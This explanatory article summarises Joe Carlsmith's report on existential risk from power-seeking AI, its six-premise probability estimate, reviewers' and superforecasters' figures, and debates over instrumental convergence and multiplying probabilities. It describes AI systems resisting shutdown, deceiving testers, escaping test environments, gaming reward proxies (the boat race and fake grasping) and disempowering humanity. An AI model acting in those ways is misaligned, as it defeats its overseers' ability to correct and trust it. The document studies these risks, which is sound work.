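# Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" and its reviews

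## What the report argues, premise by premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Joe Carlsmith (2021) is a report on one way artificial intelligence could ruin humanity's future. In this scenario, people build AI systems that make plans and act on them, some systems pursue objectives their designers did not intend, they seek power because it helps with those objectives, and humans permanently lose control. Carlsmith split the scenario into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach, whether or not it kills everyone. Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022, and others who worked through the same premises reached very different numbers.

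Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, among other causes. It was part of the organisation's "Worldview Investigations", a programme of long studies on disputed questions that affect its grantmaking. Carlsmith described his conclusions as rough and unstable, and said they were not the organisation's views. He made a draft public in April 2021 and posted the report to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022. A shorter version is a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), a collection about the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

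Nick Bostrom had already made a well-known version of the core argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith wanted to lay it out so that people could say which step they rejected. He left out several assumptions common in earlier versions: that AI capability would jump suddenly, that an AI would repeatedly improve itself, and that a single system would come to rule the world. He thought any of these would make a difference, but that serious risk did not depend on them. He chose 2070 as the cutoff so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the outcome.

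### APS systems

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems (for advanced, planning, strategically aware).

*Advanced capability* means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or political and military strategy. *Agentic planning* means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means this model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answer to decide what to do.

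AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith thought the same of the self-driving cars of 2021. A thermostat does not plan. GPT-3, a large model that OpenAI trained to predict text, was a harder case, because it might do something like planning internally without its output revealing it. To count as planning, it would have to choose its outputs because they promote some objective it has, so writing out a business plan on request would not be enough.

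The definition of an APS system is less demanding than that of "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". An APS system doesn't have to be good at everything or modify itself, and it can consist of many simpler programs working together. Carlsmith deliberately erred on the side of including weaker systems, some of which would not be very threatening even in large numbers. Including them makes APS systems more likely to arrive by 2070, but less likely to be able to overpower anyone.

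### Misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI system that trades stocks loses money because it misjudged a price, its designers did not intend the loss, but the cause is a lack of competence rather than a problem with the system's objectives. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

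Plenty of misaligned behaviour poses no threat to humanity as a whole. Suppose an AI system runs the electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. People may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to keep control of the grid, so engineers can correct the problem once they notice it. If the system instead breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists the engineers who come to remove it, that is misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith singles out this kind of failure because the system actively works against efforts to stop it, whereas something like nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people containing it.

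Carlsmith calls a system *fully PS-aligned* if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and *practically PS-aligned* if it shows none on the inputs it will receive. A practically PS-aligned system might therefore still seek power in misaligned ways on inputs it never receives. Designers can work toward practical PS-alignment by widening the range of inputs on which the system behaves well and by keeping other inputs away from it.

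The usual reason to expect a system with faulty objectives to seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will by default have reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals. For example, most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays switched on, acquires resources and prevents changes to its objectives. Carlsmith's version is that if an APS system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives, then we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs too.

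Carlsmith's main experimental illustration comes from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying unseen, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although neither earned any reward for this. This is a toy case, and he concedes that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. The experimenters were also not trying to discourage the behaviour, so the result is little evidence about whether training could remove it.

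One objection is that most humans plan strategically but do not seek power. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances, since few people devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A more troublesome possibility is that training produces systems that plan towards bad objectives but never consider plans that involve seizing power. He grants that this could happen, since instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and training will select strongly against power-seeking that people can see. But it seems to him delicate to achieve, because the system would have to keep passing over an option that its own model of the world shows to be useful. Still, he says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

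### The six premises

Each figure below is a credence, a person's subjective probability that a claim is true. Each is conditional on every claim higher in the table being true, which is why Carlsmith can multiply them.

| Claim (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines: it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
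| Alignment: practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this scales until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

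**Timelines.** Carlsmith spends little time on this premise and relies on other people's work. Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, put the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 above 65%. In April 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known artificial general intelligence. Surveys of AI researchers were less consistent. Depending on the wording, the median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, but the median for full automation of labour by then was only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith put little weight on the specific survey figures. Forecasting over half a century is hard, and he could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but a probability under 10% seemed to him strangely confident.

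**Incentives.** The main reason for the 80% is usefulness. Running a company, designing experiments and pursuing a military goal all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in situations that are new or where trial and error is impractical. Planning might also result from the most efficient training methods, or emerge in sophisticated systems without anyone wanting it. Carlsmith counts all three as incentives. For example, if the only cheap way to make tables is from flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

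He thinks people may not need APS systems, because collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. He also thinks predictions that AI will need the abilities humans use for a task have a poor track record. But his own example shows the limits of this reassurance. A company could replace its chief executive with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that checks whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides up the work. The combination would pursue the company's long-term earnings even though no single part does. Keeping humans in some of these roles would be a check on the whole system, at least until their slowness made them expensive to keep.

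**Alignment.** Carlsmith gives two main reasons why it is hard to control what an AI system pursues. The first is that designers usually have to work with a proxy that correlates with the behaviour they want but isn't identical to it, and a system that optimises hard for the proxy can do well on it without behaving as they intended. One system, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, which learned a grasping task from human feedback, moved its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it were grasping the object. Mistakes like these are easy to fix in weak systems, but they get harder to fix as systems become able to find strategies nobody anticipated and do things their human raters can't understand.

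Even with a perfect measure of good behaviour, training could produce a system with the wrong objectives. Much of machine learning searches for a system that scores well instead of writing objectives into it directly, and a system can score well while pursuing something else. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a program may learn to find green arrows, and it will go to the arrow even when the exit is elsewhere. Carlsmith and others compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sex and status and who use birth control. Making the system smart enough to understand what its designers want does not solve this, because the hard part is getting it to pursue those things for their own sake.

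Designers could partly address the problem by building systems with narrow skills or with short-term objectives, which leave little time for power to be useful. They could also restrict what a system is able to do, much as a firm hires a contractor without giving him access to its bank account, and give it incentives not to misbehave. Carlsmith expects some of this to help. But people will want long-term projects automated, general skills are valuable, and the controls have to keep up as the systems improve. Tests may also mislead, since a strategically aware system may behave well because it is being tested.

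All this would matter less if nobody deployed flawed systems, and often nobody will. For example, a house-cleaning robot that kills cats would not sell. Carlsmith worries about a system that does excellent work in every test but would still seek power in some situation the tests did not cover. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and will design vaccines and win elections in return for food and entertainment. He argues that somebody would use the chimps when the next pandemic came, even if everyone knew they might turn on their keepers if they got the chance.

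He still thinks this premise is more likely false than true. He thinks full PS-alignment looks very difficult, but the premise concerns practical PS-alignment, and he is much less sure that this is as hard. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking in training might help a lot, provided people keep realistic control over what the systems can do afterwards. Deception is also a fairly specific behaviour, because the system has to care about the longer term, stand to gain enough from deployment, and get past people who will be looking for it. His 40% estimate reflects both how hard it is to build safe systems and how often unsafe ones will look good enough to use.

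**High-impact failures.** The threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and far less than the $16 trillion that one estimate puts on Covid-19 in the United States alone. Carlsmith's 65% probability follows largely from the earlier premises. If faulty systems are much easier to build than safe ones, and tempting to use, it takes only some incautious developers for them to be deployed. The developer gets the profits while most of the possible harm falls on others, as with carbon emissions. Competition makes this worse, because rivals can pull ahead while a cautious company works on safety, and that company may lower its standards to keep up. As more companies and governments become able to build APS systems, the chance grows that one of them is reckless or mistaken.

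Competition does not always erode safety, however. Drug companies compete hard to be first, but regulation, liability and market pressure maintain their safety standards. Failures are also expensive for whoever causes them. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith also expects a good number of warning shots, early and contained failures that alert people to a danger before it is too late to correct. A laboratory might catch a fairly weak system lying to its developers or trying to break out of a test environment. Trillion-dollar failures would then happen only if people had seen such warnings and not done enough about them.

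**Disempowerment.** Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage goes on to permanently disempower nearly everyone. A system that wants power would still have to get hold of computers, money, factories or human helpers, against the defences of its own time, which may include other AI systems that work for humans. Large failures would also set off what he calls corrective feedback loops, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps global bans. There is some precedent for this, since nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and people have largely held off from cloning humans.

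Set against this are several ways in which correction could fail:

- Noticing a problem does not solve it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they cannot detect.
- More capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts at power would get caught. Visible failures may then become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and people may conclude that they have fixed it.
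- Some developers will carry on regardless. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, and emissions are still a problem.
- If AI capabilities rise very fast, there is less time for any of the corrections to take hold.

Carlsmith argues that humans could lose power to AI systems even if no single system took over, just as chimpanzees are at our mercy although no single human rules the world. He thinks the situation would already look dire by the time misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, though the world might still respond effectively.

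**Catastrophe.** Carlsmith gives this premise 95%, though he says he has not thought about it very much. He has some doubt because the AI systems might create a good future without us. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent beings come to share the right values, or perhaps the systems would be conscious and lead happy lives. He is not persuaded that values would converge because some goals are intrinsically right, since a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He finds other reasons for convergence, such as the benefits of cooperation among intelligent agents, harder to assess. He thinks sharing power with AI may eventually be right, and does not hold that humans have a deep right to rule over it, but he objects to having that outcome forced on people before they understand what they are choosing.

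### The total and how firmly he held it

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises, such as one that begins when a system escapes from a laboratory without anyone deciding to deploy it. The alignment and disempowerment premises, at 40% each, lower the total most. Raising both to 80% would bring it to about 21%. Assuming that APS systems will be feasible before 2070 removes the 65% for timelines and raises the original 5.1% to about 8%.

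Carlsmith himself tried low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, which gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He took this instability as a further reason not to put much weight on the numbers. He also warned that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can bias the result, and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

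Two more of Carlsmith's doubts came from taking what he calls the "outside view" and considering how far to trust arguments of this type in general. First, the whole picture felt to him like one very specific way for things to go, and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussing them had considered. Second, the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and he expected this to have coloured his judgement in ways he could not fully correct. He tried to allow for both doubts in his credences, but only hazily.

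In a one-line note from May 2022, Carlsmith said that his overall estimate had risen since he made the report public and was now above 10%. He did not update his credences for the six premises, so the note does not show which of them had changed.

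## What the reviewers and superforecasters concluded

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's draft, and twelve of the reviews are public. Ten reviewers gave their names: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

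Most reviewers filled in a standard questionnaire, in which they summarised the argument, said where it failed to persuade them, and gave a rough probability for each premise. The instructions explained probabilities through bets. For example, someone who thinks a claim is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the claim comes true. Carlsmith replied within many of the reviews, so several read like a conversation.

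Carlsmith later explained that Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in either direction, and wanted their best objections. It approached others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. One reader was surprised to find no mainstream machine-learning researchers among the reviewers. Carlsmith said he would like more reviews from them, but that their reactions had not been the priority. The figures below therefore don't show what the field thought, and they vary partly because Open Philanthropy sought out people it expected to disagree.

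| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
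| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no figure | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | no figure | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
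| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares based his overall figure on a shorter, three-premise version of the argument, and chose his six separate figures off the cuff. The second anonymous reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise. Reviewers' overall figures also don't always equal the product of their six separate figures. For example, Kokotajlo's six multiply to about 44%, but his overall figure is 65%.

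Thorstad and Kokotajlo nearly agree about timelines, and both assign 98% to the catastrophe premise. Almost all of the difference between their totals comes from alignment, where Thorstad gives 0.1% and Kokotajlo 75%, and disempowerment, where Thorstad gives 0.5% and Kokotajlo 95%. If Thorstad adopted Kokotajlo's figures for those two premises, his total would rise from 0.00002% to about 3%.

Milder disagreements can also produce a large difference in the total. Aschenbrenner gives the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment and high-impact failures but lower figures for the other three premises, and his total is a tenth of Carlsmith's. Wallace's estimate is 2%, mostly because he thinks APS systems are unlikely to arrive by 2070. If they do, his other figures imply about a 17% chance that humanity loses power to them.

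### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought that other capable systems and institutions would usually stop an AI system that tried to seize power. His example of a misaligned agent was China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, yet competition still holds it in check. He said much the same of Amazon. Against a rogue AI, people would have specialised cyber-defence programs, could set one AI system to fight another, and could blockade shipments of computing hardware or bomb data centres. He thought humans would lose only if one system leapt far ahead of everything else, or if many different systems failed in the same way and kept up a joint deception for years.

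Carlsmith answered with his comparison to chimpanzees, which competition among humans did not protect. He imagined several very powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and able to hold the others back. That balance would not protect people who could no longer compete with any of them. The systems wouldn't need to coordinate to fail either, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. And to win a fight by using a misaligned system of their own, people would have to give it resources and autonomy while preventing it from using them for its own ends, which is close to the problem they started with.

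Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner disagreed less than this suggests. Carlsmith agreed that people might stay competitive for a while through cybersecurity, control of computing hardware, and useful work from systems they don't fully trust. He thought this would at best delay the problem if AI kept improving, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to be enough. Carlsmith also expected complicated bargaining between humans and various AI systems, with no single AI bloc united against us, and he took some comfort from that. The chimpanzee comparison shows that competition among AIs is not enough to protect humans. It is weaker evidence that humans would lose, since chimpanzees could not design, test or switch off the first humans.

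### Would AI systems seek power by default?

Garfinkel, in his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the case. He accepted that most objectives one could write down would favour grabbing power, but doubted that this implies much about the systems people will actually train.

Suppose trainers punish a system for anything close to violence and for using the one door in its training environment marked "FIRE EXIT". In a new building, it may use other fire exits because it only learned to avoid that particular door. This system is misaligned but still avoids violence. Garfinkel saw no reason to think such cases would be rare.

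His other example was a toy car that chooses at the start whether to turn on its engine. Turning it on allows a huge number of possible journeys, while leaving it off allows only one, so nearly every possible objective favours turning it on. But a trainer who gives negative feedback whenever the engine starts will soon have a car that leaves it off. Finer control over the car's speed would multiply the number of journeys without making the training harder.

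He also thought human history was a poor guide because evolution often rewarded violence and domination, which people training AI systems would almost never do on purpose. By high-end estimates of violent death in prehistory, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about 0.25 murders each.

Carlsmith conceded that the fire-exit example showed his argument applies better to objectives about outcomes than to rules about conduct, and said he needed to be clearer about this. He said one of his main sources of optimism was that trainers might simply be able to instil a strong dislike of power-seeking. But a system trained not to kill people might find a near substitute, such as freezing them. Trainers also can't punish everything that looks like power-seeking, because they will want their systems to keep running and to learn new things. He was more worried that feedback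 rewards good behaviour whatever the reasoning behind it. If a system behaves well in order to gain power later, training strengthens that reasoning too.

Thorstad had asked in his review for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out how much such an argument would have to prove. It is easy to accept that power would help with many goals, harder to show that many agents would therefore pursue it, and harder still to show that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as Carlsmith's argument requires. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system can also be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it is slightly too keen on people drinking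 green tea.

Thorstad argues that the known cases of training gone wrong fall far short of the misalignment Carlsmith's argument requires, and that many of them involve very simple systems. He contrasts them with language models, which have a good grasp of morality. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence against Carlsmith, because the systems he worries about would give the same answer: they understand what people want but pursue something else.

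Thorstad is more persuasive about attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, where he concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they shuffle an agent's values among the possible states of the world and count how often each choice comes out best. In a simplified case where shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of five others, the agent's favourite outcome requires staying on in five shuffles out of six. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to resist being switched off.

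Thorstad responds by replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can count sheep forever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents would choose to go there. If a defender of the theorem replies that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad adds that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, and that this doesn't make a decent person more likely to harm her. Garfinkel makes the same point with his toy car example.

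Other philosophers have looked for a more general result. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that even agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, but he does not count power-seeking among these tendencies. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is a convergent goal. He models an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events, and whose ranking of the final outcomes is drawn at random. He concludes that the claim has some truth but may not predict much. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, since a fortune and a seat in government, for instance, are useful for different things. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute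 power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful whatever the agent's goals are.

The disempowerment premise is about near-absolute power, so Tarsney's result helps Carlsmith in the case he cares about most. But the result assumes goals are drawn at random, and the critics' main complaint is that training doesn't work that way. They have a strong case that instrumental convergence needs to be combined with an account of how training shapes a system's objectives. This falls well short of justifying Thorstad's 0.1% for the alignment premise, because finding a gap in the argument for a claim doesn't make the claim that unlikely.

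### Would people heed the warnings?

Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots but told Aschenbrenner he took little comfort from them. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of the optimism about AI risk depended on warning shots. He saw many ways the world might not get a suitable one, and he expected a poor response if it did. Soares (2021) was harsher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he pictured developers who find their system drawing up plans to kill everyone. They retrain it until the plans stop appearing, and the project goes ahead even though some of their colleagues warn that the retraining has only hidden the problem.

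Soares's main evidence was Covid-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, although he thought its benefits were dubious and only a handful of academics defended it. AI, by contrast, would have enormous business interests behind it. Soares also expected few warning shots, because a system would have to be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, and he thought AI might pass through that range very quickly.

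Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage than Covid-19. He could imagine research bans, and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres, if a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon, and people could stop it only by turning off the whole internet. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought the range of such events was too narrow for one to be likely. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this. He was already considering a higher probability of disempowerment, because he thought a world with trillion-dollar AI failures might well be one where humans lose control altogether.

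Aschenbrenner used the same pandemic to argue the opposite, that societies are far too cautious about new technology. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, though he thought such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. American regulators also halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects. Both men may be right about Covid-19, because regulators can be strict about harms they would be blamed for and still neglect a risk that nobody is clearly responsible for. The pandemic doesn't show which kind of risk AI would be.

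Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how much time people would have to solve alignment. Soares expected only a short gap between the first sufficiently capable system and the first reckless deployment. If alignment took longer than that, he thought people would fail at it, even if it wasn't extraordinarily difficult. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems advanced enough to provide evidence about the problem, but weak enough for people to learn from their mistakes.

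### Would losing power be a catastrophe?

Aschenbrenner gave the last premise 50%, against Carlsmith's 95%. He expected people to stop any AI with really bad objectives, so he thought the systems that ended up in charge would mostly be slightly misaligned ones that nobody had tried very hard to resist. His example was an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, but spends too little on opera, which he compared to the party one didn't vote for winning an election. He also thought that AI systems might well have better values than ours, because even a crude process like evolution had produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and perhaps training would too.

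Carlsmith disagreed about which scenarios the premise covers. He thought that by that stage of the argument, people would usually have wanted to keep control and failed. He also doubted that GDP would remain a good guide to human welfare once a very powerful system was maximising it. As for better values, he asked whether Aschenbrenner really expected a system trained to maximise clicks on a website to end up with something like human morality. If the system only wanted clicks, and Aschenbrenner still couldn't say whether its values were worth less than his own, Carlsmith suspected that Aschenbrenner was sceptical about morality in general.

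Tarsney, who gave 80%, had a different reason for doubt. He thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans should have given the AI systems power but refused. Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment allows such cases because it requires only that the loss of power be unintended. These doubts don't change the totals very much. Aschenbrenner's 50% roughly halves his estimate, while his doubts about timelines and disempowerment together cut it by a factor of about five.

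### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also paid for a second set of reviews, through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Twenty-one superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, independently answered nearly the same questionnaire in September 2022. Ten of them were classed as AI experts. The group then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made their final revisions in May 2023.

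| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 (median) | Final round, May 2023 (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. Multiplying their final medians for the first four gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what would happen after that damage. The superforecasters thought people would almost certainly recover, and most doubted that humanity's permanent loss of power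 would be an existential catastrophe.

Individual answers varied widely around these medians. In the 2022 round, answers on disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%, and overall estimates ranged from almost zero to 15%. One superforecaster answered "20% or around 0%".

Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The final medians were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters saw a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. That is compatible with their 1%, since it assumes that AGI arrives and allows another 130 years for things to go wrong. Their view that APS systems were twice as likely as AGI by 2070 is harder to explain. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential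 risk?"*, wondered whether they differ by that much.

Carlsmith lowered his confidence slightly in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone on questions reaching decades ahead, where their record is less proven. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. He also regarded the catastrophe premise as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no one special authority. Still, he reasoned that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones had to make him less so. He also granted that good forecasters may be best at weighing considerations against each other, a skill that might not show in their written arguments.

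The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate exercise in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, has since provided some evidence about that record. Thirty-eight of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. Language models did better than expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%.

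This is a good reason to distrust the 12% forecast for AGI by 2043. It matters less to the dispute with Carlsmith, because Good Judgment's superforecasters were already more confident than he was that APS systems would arrive by 2070. They disagreed with him about whether people would regain control after a trillion-dollar failure, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

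## Whether multiplying six probabilities gives a sound estimate

Carlsmith's 5%, like most of the reviewers' totals, comes from multiplying six numbers. Nobody disputes the rule behind this. For any claims A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the pattern extends to six claims. It holds however closely the claims are related, because each factor already takes the earlier claims as true. The dispute is about whether people can come up with the right factors.

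Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. At first, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the second step then has an 82% chance. If each step keeps happening, the third has an 89% chance and the rest about 90%. The correct probability of all six steps happening is 27%, about 17 times higher than the first estimate.

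Carlsmith warned that people may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. His own premises make it hard to imagine what the world would be like if they were true. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a probabilistic model built on them and a workshop where people tried to use it. Participants noticed that even if alignment is hard, some careful developers may have aligned systems. To estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar failure, they had to average over worlds where aligned systems help with defence, worlds where warning shots have already provoked a strong response, and worlds where a misaligned system appears too quickly for anyone to react.

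People may also be reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 80% multiply to 26%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely has to give each step more than 98% on average, which sounds overconfident even if the total is right.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives only a lower bound on the risk, because a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith told Soares that he didn't think such cases came close to making up half the risk, since nearly every story of AI catastrophe includes the last three premises. The workshop participants were less sure about the premise that requires a trillion dollars of damage, which seemed to them to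 fit poorly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. But even if such cases did make up half the risk, Carlsmith's 5% would only become 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already grouped these errors as the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would clear the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to list more stages.

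One election is not much evidence against a forecast of 2%, because unlikely things happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more careful statement of the charge, grants that Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was to keep the last two hurdles at 50% each even assuming Trump had cleared the first four. Replacing Silver's combined 25% for those two hurdles with the markets' 74% raises his total only from 1.6% to 4.6%. Any further correction would have to come from the first four hurdles.

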